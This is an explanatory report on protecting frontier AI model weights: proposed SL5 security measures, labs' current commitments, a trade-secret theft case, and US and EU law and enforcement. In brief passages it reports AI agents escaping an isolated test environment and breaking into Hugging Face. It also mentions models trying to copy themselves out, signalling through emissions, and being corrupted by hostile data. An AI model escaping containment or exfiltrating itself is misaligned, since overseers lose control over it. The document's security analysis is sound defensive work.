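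In a test on an open model with 30 billion parameters, the check reduced the share of traffic that could secretly carry data to less than 0.5%. For a one-terabyte model and roughly a terabyte of traffic per day, this would extend the theft from about one day to more than 200. That is a large gain for a public service, but stealing a copy half the size would take only about 100 days. Frontier models are also much larger than those tested. Rinberg and colleagues present the method mainly as a step from SL3 to SL4.

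### What the limit does to training across several sites

Labs that lack the space or electricity to train a model at one site may want to train it at several. Each site then computes a list of corrections to the weights, roughly one per parameter, and the sites combine their lists before continuing so that their copies stay the same. For the example model, each list is about as big as the model itself, so one exchange would take 93 days at 1 megabit per second. Normal training requires exchanges far more often than that.

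Under the draft, people have to carry larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could work this way by exchanging their corrections once a day during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. They admit that training across sites may be infeasible. A lab would then have to fit the whole training run into one facility, whose power supply would limit the size of the model.

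### Buildings that leak nothing

All equipment on the closed network must be in a building or room based on the rules for a SCIF (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility), where the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form one unbroken, sound-insulated shell, normally without windows. People enter through a small space between two locked doors, which stops a stranger from slipping in behind an employee. Only the most closely vetted staff may be inside without an escort, and always at least two at a time. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones stay outside. If an alarm goes off, guards must arrive within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the facility stores its secrets.

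The shell also blocks emissions that could reveal to a spy what a computer is doing. Metal shielding stops radio waves, and other equipment smooths out small changes in the power supply, which can also reveal information. Racks that hold the protected models need a second shield, which must weaken signals to one ten-billionth of their power (a reduction of 100 decibels) across a wide range of frequencies. Thiergart and colleagues add that the racks could stop an advanced AI model from deliberately sending messages through its computer's emissions.

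The draft requires any cable carrying data from an enclave out of the building to run through a hardened and alarmed pipe. This is stricter than the government's ordinary SCIF rules, which require such a pipe only if the data is unencrypted. The draft leaves open whether an enclave needs its own building or only its own room or rack, and whether every rack needs the full 100 decibels. It also allows a lab to apply fewer of the SCIF rules if it is worried only about theft of the weights and not about sabotage or algorithmic secrets.

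### Chips that keep the weights encrypted

Encryption protects stored weights, but a computer normally has to decrypt them before it can use them. AI models run on specialized chips called accelerators, housed in servers that also have a general-purpose processor called the host. The host runs a lot of complicated software, so an intruder is likely to find a flaw there, and in an ordinary server the host can read the accelerator's memory.

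The draft would prevent the host computer from reading the model's weights. The weights would arrive at the accelerator encrypted and be decrypted only inside it. The accelerator would control its own memory and encrypt all data before the host could access it or before sending it to other accelerators. A thief who controlled the host or tapped the wires between chips would get only encrypted data.

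Each accelerator contains a secret key, installed at the factory, that it can use to prove its identity and which software it has loaded. Other machines require this proof, called attestation, before they send the chip anything sensitive. The chip also needs protection against anyone opening or probing it, and might erase its secrets if it detects an attempt.

Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs have described a similar approach, called "confidential inference", in which only servers verified as trustworthy can read the data. Anthropic presents it as one part of its protection for model weights.

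Encryption leaves one gap that is harder to close. An intruder might combine several approved operations, each harmless on its own, to carry data out. Thiergart and colleagues mention two possible defenses. The chip could check that operations happen in an approved order, or the lab could merge many operations into larger programs and verify each program as a whole. Neither has been shown to work for everything a lab does, including training and studying a model's internals.

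### Checking what comes in

All of this depends on equipment that no one has tampered with. Someone who altered a chip at the factory could bypass every other protection in it. The draft therefore calls for labs to keep an inventory of their suppliers, pass security requirements down to subcontractors, and buy from more than one company where possible. It also calls for them to examine important parts with X-rays and electrical tests, and to test a sample of accelerators to confirm that the security features work as promised. Thiergart said in 2025 that there was no time to move the whole supply chain to the United States, so other measures would have to make up for the risk of using foreign parts.

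Data can also be dangerous, because training text, software or even a question to a model might contain material designed to corrupt the model or take control of what it does. This becomes a security problem once AI models write the lab's code and help to guard its systems, since a manipulated model could give attackers access from the inside. Under the draft, labs hold all outside data in a separate area until a screening program has examined it, and people review whatever the program flags.

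### What does not exist yet

Several of these measures are still only plans. The most important missing piece is probably an accelerator whose security does not depend on the host. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory separation and code checking rely on a protected area of the host's processor. Commercial chipmakers also do not promise that their chips will resist physical attacks. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the need to trust the host, but it is not a product that labs can order in large numbers.

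New security features must be included in a chip's design before it goes to the factory, and developing them takes years. A lab that wants accelerators with these features by 2028 or 2029 must persuade a chipmaker to add them well before then. Chip providers take part in the task force, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, but this does not commit them to making the chips. Thiergart and colleagues list whether such chips will be available in time as an open question.

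In 2024, RAND hoped for a module that would hold the weights in a tamper-proof case and never release them, even to the lab's own staff, but it knew of no existing version. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still listed this module among the ten most important things to work on, based on the views of more than 20 specialists and officials. Encryption during use ranked higher, in fourth place.

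There is also no reliable way to screen for hostile data, and money may not solve this quickly. Thiergart and colleagues say the best available methods are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker and that the field needs research breakthroughs. For now, they require labs to isolate incoming data and invest in that research.

Nobody has shown that long-distance connections can withstand a top intelligence service, even with several encryption devices in a row. If they cannot, a lab would have to move its researchers to where its computers are or rely more on couriers. Thiergart thought few frontier engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

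According to an essay from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, no existing facility or plan can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. The essay recommends starting with small sites that only run finished models. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model found after training to be more dangerous than expected.

It may now be possible to build such a site. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for SL5 buildings in which trained models answer questions but no training takes place. The design uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave correctly. The report concludes that proven technology is enough to build these centres today, a clear advance on the 2024 view that SL5 was not yet possible. But the software has to stay fixed,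 and few people and connections are allowed. RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would not protect a lab while it was still creating a model.

### The plan for 2028 or 2029

The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to do so. A lab would construct the buildings, order the chips and prepare the staff early, then work fairly normally until its models became dangerous enough to need full protection.

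This plan makes sense only if the slow parts are finished before the decision. Six months might be enough to move a model into a completed building and disconnect the network, but not to design a new chip. The task force has begun to build mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs, according to MATS, a research training programme. The government's public work is at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a first draft from July by the US standards agency NIST, looks for gaps in AI data centre security and gives basic recommendations.

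The long preparation is a problem for both a mandate and a takeover. A law passed in a crisis could not supply suitable chips in time, and a government that seized a lab in 2027 would get only the chips and buildings the lab already had. A mandate could help most by requiring the preparations years ahead, when the danger might still seem too distant to justify the cost.

### Which measures depend on the owner

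Most of the design works the same way whoever owns the lab. A slow cable would limit data transfer just as much in a government building. A state project would probably buy its accelerators from the same few companies, and it would face the same unsolved problem of hostile data. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 study, told AI Frontiers that a Manhattan Project for AI would need SL5 only if it had to resist a highly capable rival with its own AI project, such as China. Supporters of a takeover have this rival in mind, so their project would need the whole design too.

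| Measure | What it requires | Does it depend on ownership? |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap, enclaves, signed code and a limit on outgoing data | Engineering, and acceptance of slower work | No |
| SCIF-grade buildings and shielding | Time, money and someone to approve the building | No, but a company should not be its own judge |
| Accelerators that keep weights encrypted | Chipmakers willing to design them years ahead | No |
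| Screening of hostile data | Research breakthroughs | No |
| The government's best encryption devices and trusted chip factories | Government cooperation | No, a government contract can be enough |
| Deep vetting of staff | Probably government help | Not obviously |

Some of the best equipment is reserved for the government and its contractors. Examples are encryption devices that the NSA has certified to a higher standard than the commercial ones in the draft, and chips that the Trusted Foundry programme provides from approved factories. A private lab could qualify for both by working for the government. The Institute for Progress says agencies have also kept some tamper-protection technology from industry because it is sensitive, and suggests that the agencies license or release it.

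The draft leaves two decisions to the lab that a mandate would have to take away. The lab's own security chief or site manager approves its secure buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues themselves wonder how much this self-approval is worth. The lab also decides which models are capable enough to need SL5. A lab that makes its money by selling access to its best model has a reason to set that threshold high, because a model protected at SL5 cannot go on the public internet. A regulator could make both decisions without the government owning the lab.

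Government ownership may matter more for funding. The Institute for Progress expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars and thinks they are unlikely to be built without government support. It proposes that the government own the sites and run them in partnership with industry, like the Department of Energy's national laboratories. But a government can own a secure data centre and still let a private lab use it.

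A state owner would be under less commercial pressure, but it would still have users. If the armed forces wanted the best model at hundreds of bases, they would face the same limits on outgoing data and the same doubts about long-distance connections.

Missing chips and poor data screening raise the risk of theft under both a mandate, p(m), and state ownership, p(s). These problems are reasons to expect both risks to be high for some years, but they do little to widen the gap between p(m) and p(s). If state ownership offers a real security advantage, it must come mainly from better control of people, stricter enforcement or a greater willingness to pay.

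## How well are frontier labs protected now, and what does the law require?

Every frontier lab is still below SL5. Outsiders can't easily tell how far below, because labs publish security promises more readily than evidence that they keep them. Some protections may also be secret. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration was developing secret safety measures with AI companies.

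### Which attackers the labs promise to stop

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), published in February with guidance from more than 100 experts, surveys research on AI risks. It found that some developers had committed to stopping crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds roughly to SL3. Others had made no public security commitments.

Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The new measures included a limit on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. The company said these measures should stop criminal groups, corporate spies and state hackers who attack many targets at once. It did not promise to stop a state that had specifically targeted Anthropic.

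Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's levels directly. It recommended about SL2 for models that could seriously help with cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. It also warned that one lab's security would do much less good if other labs did not match it, the competitive problem Aschenbrenner described.

Other labs were less specific. In August 2025 xAI described its security as sufficient against a "motivated non-state actor". OpenAI's 2025 framework listed the kinds of controls a highly capable model needs but did not place them on RAND's scale.

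Google DeepMind thus recommended SL4, not SL5, for the kind of model at issue in the argument for nationalization. A lab could keep the strictest of these promises and still have its model stolen by the attacker Aschenbrenner feared.

Labs can also withdraw their promises. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and critics cited the decision in a public statement that November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The earlier policy had made adequate security one of the conditions for continuing with more dangerous models, so dropping the commitments removed a penalty Anthropic had imposed on itself for inadequate security.

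### How outsiders rate the promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, which researchers at the non-profit SaferAI adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most labs could improve a good deal by adopting what others already do.

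These scores are weak evidence of how hard it is to break into a lab. Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a lab would score badly if it didn't publish its excellent defences, and could score well while ignoring its own framework. Most of the criteria also concern matters other than theft. Information security is part of a category called risk treatment, which also includes safeguards against misuse. The median score for risk treatment was 21 per cent.

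They found that many frameworks said a company "may consider" an important step or would take it "as appropriate". Several promised to develop a protection later without specifying it. Some companies judged their own risk partly by what competitors were doing, which could let them all lower their standards together. Some had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

Few of the companies had anyone inside who could challenge a decision to put speed ahead of security. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer. These gaps make the stories former OpenAI employees told Harris and Harris easier to believe, since a serious flaw can stay open for months if nobody independent has the job of making sure it is fixed.

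### The public record of thefts

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of a frontier model's weights being stolen. RAND counted leaks of Meta's and Mistral's weights, but the people who leaked them had received their copies legitimately.

The lack of confirmed model thefts is only weak evidence that the defences work. Stealing a file leaves the original in place, and an intelligence service would try to hide the theft. A lab that discovered it might also keep it quiet.

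In early 2023 a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work, and took details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI built its models. Metz (2024) reported in the New York Times article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets* that executives told the staff but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. They may have been right, but counterintelligence officers are better placed to judge that.

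In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### The Google engineer who took 2,000 pages

The best-documented theft from a frontier developer involved trade secrets rather than weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material into a personal account on Google's cloud service, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's January 2026 press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

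The documents described the chips, networking equipment and software that let thousands of processors work together to train large models. A rival could use them to build a better supercomputer, but could not run them as it could a stolen model. Ding told potential investors that he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. While still at Google, he had discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and had begun founding another.

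His methods were simple. Prosecutors alleged in the 2024 indictment that he pasted material from Google's files into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them. They also alleged that while he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria found too little evidence of either. Prosecutors had shown the jury Ding's application to a Chinese government talent programme, in which he wrote of helping China reach computing capabilities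 "on par with the international level". If even that was insufficient, prosecutors will often struggle to prove that a lab employee was working for a state.

Each trade-secret conviction carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). Ding is appealing too (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

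In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and on four others. One was MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had bought a stake in Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry objected, saying the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

The case suggests that Google's security was weak at the time. The ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet Ding kept copying for almost a year. A system at SL3 should stop this kind of insider. Google may have guarded its model weights more closely than its engineering documents, so the case does not show how easily Ding could have taken a model.

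The threat of prison, which Aschenbrenner listed among a government's advantages, did not deter Ding. Ding's sentence might have been harsher if the documents had been classified, because official secrets laws do not always require proof that a foreign government benefited. The government can classify work at private contractors as well as in its own laboratories, so it does not need to own a lab to have this advantage.

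### What the law requires now

Four laws bear most directly on how a frontier lab must protect its models.

| Law | Who must comply | Duty to protect weights | Attackers in view | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 of the US defence act for 2026 | Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Department of Defense | Yes, once the department adds the rules to its contracts | The most capable hackers, for the most capable systems | None in the section itself |
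| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers | The lab must publish its own policy and follow it | Insiders and outsiders, at a level the lab chooses | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Mainly through a published safety framework | No set level | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
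| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Yes, at an "adequate" level | Under the Code, at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The laws mostly aim to stop people from breaking in or carrying secrets out. They do little about distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a lab's model.

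### The Pentagon's suppliers

Section 1513 comes closer than any other American law to a mandatory security standard. The text in AGORA covers model weights, source code, training data and "details of any methods and algorithms" used to develop a system. The department must concentrate on the most capable systems, which foreign hackers are most likely to want. Its strictest requirements for these systems must give protection "similar to" that of national security systems, the government networks used for intelligence, weapons and military command.

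However, the duty covers only AI that the department acquires, along with the components used to develop it. A lab could sell the department one model while using a much better one internally to automate its research. The section probably wouldn't cover the better model until the department bought it, although it might cover any methods the two models shared.

In *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) doubted that the department would weigh security fairly against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had written in a January strategy memo that "speed wins", and a presidential memorandum in June gave officials 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold thought Congress might have to press the department to take the risks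 seriously.

The department's progress report was due to Congress by 16 June 2026. In July, Basumallik and colleagues were still encouraging outside experts to look for chances to influence the framework, which suggests the department had not finished it.

Section 1513 itself sets no fine, so a lab that falls short risks only its business with the department.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would require any company that supplied a frontier model to the department to report stolen weights or unauthorized access to them within 72 hours of discovery. The same deadline would apply to credible evidence of an attempted theft, attempts by a foreign adversary to use an insider, and cases in which a model tried to copy itself out. The department would pass the reports to the NSA's AI security centre and Cyber Command and notify Congress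 within a week.

The reporting duty would apply to any model the contractor developed, including those it did not sell to the Pentagon. The bill would therefore give the government information about a lab's most valuable internal systems, which section 1513 may not cover. But it sets no minimum level of protection and no penalty for failing to report. It would also help only with thefts that a lab had noticed. Gillibrand introduced it on 2 June, and the Senate sent it to the Armed Services Committee.

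A later bipartisan Senate bill would take a similarly light approach, combining new reporting requirements with voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, October 2026).

The 2027 defence bill gave Congress another opportunity to legislate, because lawmakers treat the annual bill as one they must pass. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Basumallik and colleagues found provisions in the drafts on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the defence department. These provisions are useful but much narrower than a requirement that every frontier lab reach a given level of security. A text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization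 Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, dated 8 December 2026, includes a trial of automated tools for managing data security in AI systems.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. This requirement covers models that a lab keeps for its own use, which a law that applies only to products would miss, but the lab decides how much security to promise.

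The penalty may encourage weak promises. Stelling and colleagues noted that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A lab that promises SL4 and reaches only SL3 takes a legal risk, but it might take almost none if it promised only "appropriate" security, even if it reached just SL2. The vague wording that SaferAI found in the frameworks therefore helps the companies in court as well as in public debate.

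SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer might not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied a model and used it for research. The law mainly addresses catastrophic accidents and misuse, and its drafters did not design it as a counterintelligence measure.

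New York's RAISE Act will take a similar approach from 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by The Paypers. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company the act covers.

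Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors could discover that a lab is not doing what it promised, which would make labs' promises more reliable. But audits alone would not make the promised protections strong enough to stop a nation-state attacker.

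### Europe's broader duty

The European Union regulates the protection of models more directly. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, to protect them against unauthorized access, release and theft (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The rule applies to American labs that offer such models in Europe.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Signatories choose a security goal based on the threats they expect, then adopt measures such as encryption, access controls, simulated attacks and protection against insiders. They must also guard against a model copying itself out of the company's control. The protection should last until the company publishes or securely deletes the model's weights.

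The Code requires a company's security goal to cover insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. A lab that expects Chinese intelligence to target it should therefore plan for such an attack. But the Code does not require every lab to withstand a top-priority state operation, and a company can dispute what it should have expected.

Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Bengio and colleagues. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the AI Act itself still applies to it, and it would have to show compliance another way.

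The possible EU fines are much larger than those in the American states. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, 3 per cent is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it interprets "adequate" security. It also faces a practical difficulty, because the best defences against spies depend on secret intelligence that the United States may not want to share with a foreign inspector.

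### The proposals in Congress

Three proposals would create a federal regulator for frontier AI. None had become law by early December 2026. Each would place the regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it would not require labs to reach SL4 or SL5. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to make it stricter after the Hugging Face incident, and Kelley (2026) reported in August that he was seeking to add language on keeping models contained (*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Such a rule could also help against spies, because limits on outgoing data and tight control of internal networks make it harder for either a model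 or a thief to get the weights out.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. A regulator could ask about security at that point, but the check would come late. A lab has something worth stealing as soon as training produces a capable model, which may be months before release, and it might never release a model that it uses only for its own research.

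The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could see how a lab handles its models before release, and might notice poor security even if their main job was to test them. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. Theft is a different problem, because the thief may intend the harmful actions.

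Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, around when the SL5 Task Force wants labs to be ready for the highest level of protection. A lab that waited for the law before ordering chips or planning buildings would miss that date by years.

### The distance to SL5

No enacted law requires every frontier lab to withstand the kind of attack the SL5 draft is designed for. Europe's security duty applies most broadly, but its Code lets each company choose its own security goal. Section 1513 is stricter about which attackers to defend against, but it applies to fewer models.

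How close section 1513 could come to SL5 depends on how the Pentagon interprets "similar to" national security systems. Some of these systems are closed networks in SCIFs, with vetted staff and NSA-certified encryption. A strict rule could therefore require several of the measures in the SL5 draft, while a lenient one might require only the paperwork and ordinary controls used for less sensitive government systems. Even a strict rule would not supply the chips and data screening that SL5 still lacks.

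In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues still described protecting weights from top-tier attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security. A $1 million fine would not persuade a lab to pay for SL5 data centres, especially since the fine applies only if the lab has promised that protection.

Advocates of a takeover can fairly use this record to argue that voluntary security is inadequate. It suggests that p(v), the risk under voluntary security, is high. It is much weaker evidence about p(m), the risk under a mandate, because no American law has yet forced a private frontier lab to defend its best models against a nation-state. To do that, Congress would have to extend something like the strictest tier of section 1513 to every frontier lab, including those that sell nothing to the Pentagon, and to the models they only use internally.

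## How would a mandatory security standard be checked and enforced?

If Congress extended a strict standard to every frontier lab, an agency would have to check compliance and act against labs that fell short. The RAND report by Mitch and colleagues sets out a detailed plan for this, based on existing American compliance regimes and interviews with 17 people between January and March 2025.

Relatively few of the 17 people worked at AI labs, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk during the change of administration. More seriously, regulated industries publish little about their actual security, so Mitch and colleagues could not say which kind of regime protects best. Their findings are mostly about what gets companies to follow the rules.

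### The four options

Mitch and colleagues rated four ways of governing lab security.

| Option | What pushes a lab to comply | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standard for developers of high-risk models | An act of Congress, with fines and suspension | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | The threat of losing government business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
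| Certification by an industry consortium | The threat of losing the certificate, and bad publicity | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with voluntary government help | Market pressure | Low | Low | Low |

A lab seeking authorization for federal use would hire an accredited assessor and submit a security plan. Approval would last perhaps two years. The industry consortium would also rely on outside auditors, but the labs would help write its standards. Mitch and colleagues thought labs might be more willing to follow such standards, and that the labs' engineers might know which protections give the most security for the money.

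The mandatory standard's "High" rating for security needs qualifying. Mitch and colleagues write that the standard could defend against nation-states, but their detailed design aims only at SL3 and SL4. It would cover every high-risk developer, but at one level below that needed to stop the attacker Aschenbrenner feared. Authorization for federal use would require the equivalent of SL5 for models that handle Secret or Top Secret data, but only from labs that want federal business. A mandate meant to replace nationalization would need to require the equivalent of SL5 from every high-risk developer.

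### One lab under the mandatory standard

Mitch and colleagues call their mandatory regime SAFE-AI, which is separate from the SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft in Congress. The regulator would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that evaluates models by voluntary agreement with the labs. Congress would give the center legal powers and more staff, and the president would appoint a five-member board, subject to Senate approval, to oversee it.

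For example, a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue has a new model that took 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The lab would register the model through a secure website, giving the type of model, an estimate of the training computation and the source of the computing power. The regulator would then assign a risk tier based on the amount of computation. Mitch and colleagues offer the tier thresholds as illustrations.

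| Tier | Training computation | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1, high risk | More than 10²⁶ operations | A security plan that meets fixed rules and also defends against nation-states; regular audits, government penetration tests and continuous reporting |
| 2, medium risk | 10²³ to 10²⁶ operations | A security plan that meets the fixed rules; yearly audits |
| 3, low risk | Fewer than 10²³ operations | Registration, and the lab's own certificate that it meets the fixed rules |

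The imaginary lab falls into Tier 1. It must look for weaknesses in its computer systems, buildings, staffing practices and suppliers, then write a plan to address them. Part of the plan covers the controls required of every lab, at about SL3. The rest explains how the lab will achieve results set by the regulator, such as preventing sophisticated state hackers from reaching, copying or altering the weights.

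If the regulator approves the plan, inspectors visit the lab to check whether it is following it. They examine the buildings and access controls, walk through the training process, and interview executives, developers, and security staff.

The checks then continue for as long as the lab stays in the tier. The lab must report a serious incident, such as unauthorized access to its systems, within 72 hours. It scans its networks for known flaws and sends the regulator the results. Every quarter it reports smaller incidents and how long its staff took to detect and respond to them. Teams from the NSA or from CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, try to break in. Employees can report violations confidentially, and the law protects them from retaliation. The former OpenAI researcher who told Harris and Harris about flaws left open for months could have used this channel to report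 them.

If a government team breaks in and reaches the weights, the regulator gives the lab a list of failings with deadlines, perhaps 30 days for critical ones and 90 for moderate ones, and holds monthly progress meetings. A lab that fixes the failings in time pays no penalty.

Fines for non-compliance would run from $100,000 to $500,000 for moderate violations, such as late incident reports, and from $500,000 to $10 million for repeatedly failing to put core protections in place. For systemic failure or wilful negligence, they would start at $10 million, with perhaps another $5 million for each day the problem continues. Mitch and colleagues suggest capping the total at a share of annual revenue, for example 2 per cent.

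For the imaginary lab, that cap is $1 billion. At $10 million plus $5 million a day, the lab would reach it after 198 days:

$10 million + (198 × $5 million) = $1,000 million

A billion-dollar fine is serious, but a lab would choose to pay it if it compared the fine only with the tens of billions that full-scale SL5 data centres might cost. The cap also makes the daily penalty useless against smaller developers, because a company with $500 million in revenue would reach the $10 million limit on the first day.

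Suspension is a much stronger threat. The regulator could stop the lab from training or deploying frontier models until it fixed the critical problems. If the order halted all the lab's sales, the lab would lose about $137 million in revenue a day, more than 27 times the daily fine. However, a government that believed it was racing China would hesitate to stop the leading American lab, and the lab's executives would know that. Mitch and colleagues found that regulators in other industries use their penalties sparingly and mostly give companies a chance to make repairs.

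### Capable models below the threshold

Computation is an imperfect guide to which models are worth stealing, because better methods keep reducing the amount a lab needs. If that amount goes on halving every eight months, as it did from 2012 to 2023, a level of ability that takes 8 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ two years later, after three halvings:

8 × 10²⁶ ÷ 2³ = 10²⁶

A lab could then build an equally dangerous model without entering Tier 1. It would still face yearly audits, but not the government penetration tests or the duty to defend against nation-states. The board could lower the threshold, but would have to halve it every eight months to keep up, and each cut would bring in more models that don't need such heavy protection. A lab could also keep a capable model below the threshold by distilling it from a larger one, or by improving it after the main training with little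 extra compute.

Algorithmic secrets don't fit the tiers, because a lab might discover a valuable training method in small experiments, months before it runs a computation large enough to fall into a tier.

Mitch and colleagues present computation only as a convenient proxy. A regulator could keep computation as an automatic trigger and also place a model in Tier 1 when tests show it can do dangerous things, such as automating AI research. The regulator could also apply the strictest tier to the whole lab once one model qualifies, since a lab's models share methods and staff. Both changes would give officials more discretion, and labs would probably challenge some of their decisions in court.

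### Fixed rules or required results

Prescriptive rules specify how a company must protect something, such as which kind of encryption to use. Outcome-based rules specify what the protection must achieve and let the company choose the means. The payment-card industry relies heavily on prescriptive rules, because shops and banks handle similar data in similar ways. The federal programme for high-risk chemical sites set 18 required outcomes, such as deterring theft, because the sites differ so much. For example, a university that stores dangerous chemicals in one building would benefit more from better access controls on that building than from a fence around the campus.

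A security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the prescriptive rules for classified work were easier to understand and follow. But a cybersecurity expert complained that companies treat such rules as a checklist and then assume they are secure. Under outcome-based rules, a company can use its freedom to spend too little on security, so an official has to judge each plan individually. A regulator with thousands of companies to watch can't do this well.

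The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, so one competent office could know each lab's security plan in detail.

The field also lacks the standards that a regulator would normally copy into fixed rules. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures that RAND listed for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards. They found no explicit standard for several of the most important measures, including monitoring how people and programs interact with the weights, and the four independent layers of defence at SL4. NIST would be the natural body to write the missing standards, but it works by consensus, which is slow. It has begun a pilot project to publish early drafts faster, but publishing early risks locking in a practice before anyone knows whether it is the best one.

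All this favours outcome-based rules, but theft by spies makes them hard to apply. The goal is to stop foreign intelligence services from copying the weights, and an inspector cannot observe whether a lab has achieved it, because a successful theft may leave no trace. The regulator therefore needs results it can measure, such as a limit on outgoing data. An official can set the number of gigabytes per year, examine the hardware that enforces the limit, and let the lab decide how to work within it. Detailed rules also make sense for shielded rooms and alarmed cables, which change slowly, but they would soon be out of date for software and the control of AI agents. SAFE-AI's mixture of the two approaches therefore seems right, although Mitch and colleagues leave most of the requirements for others to write.

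### Self-certification at defence contractors

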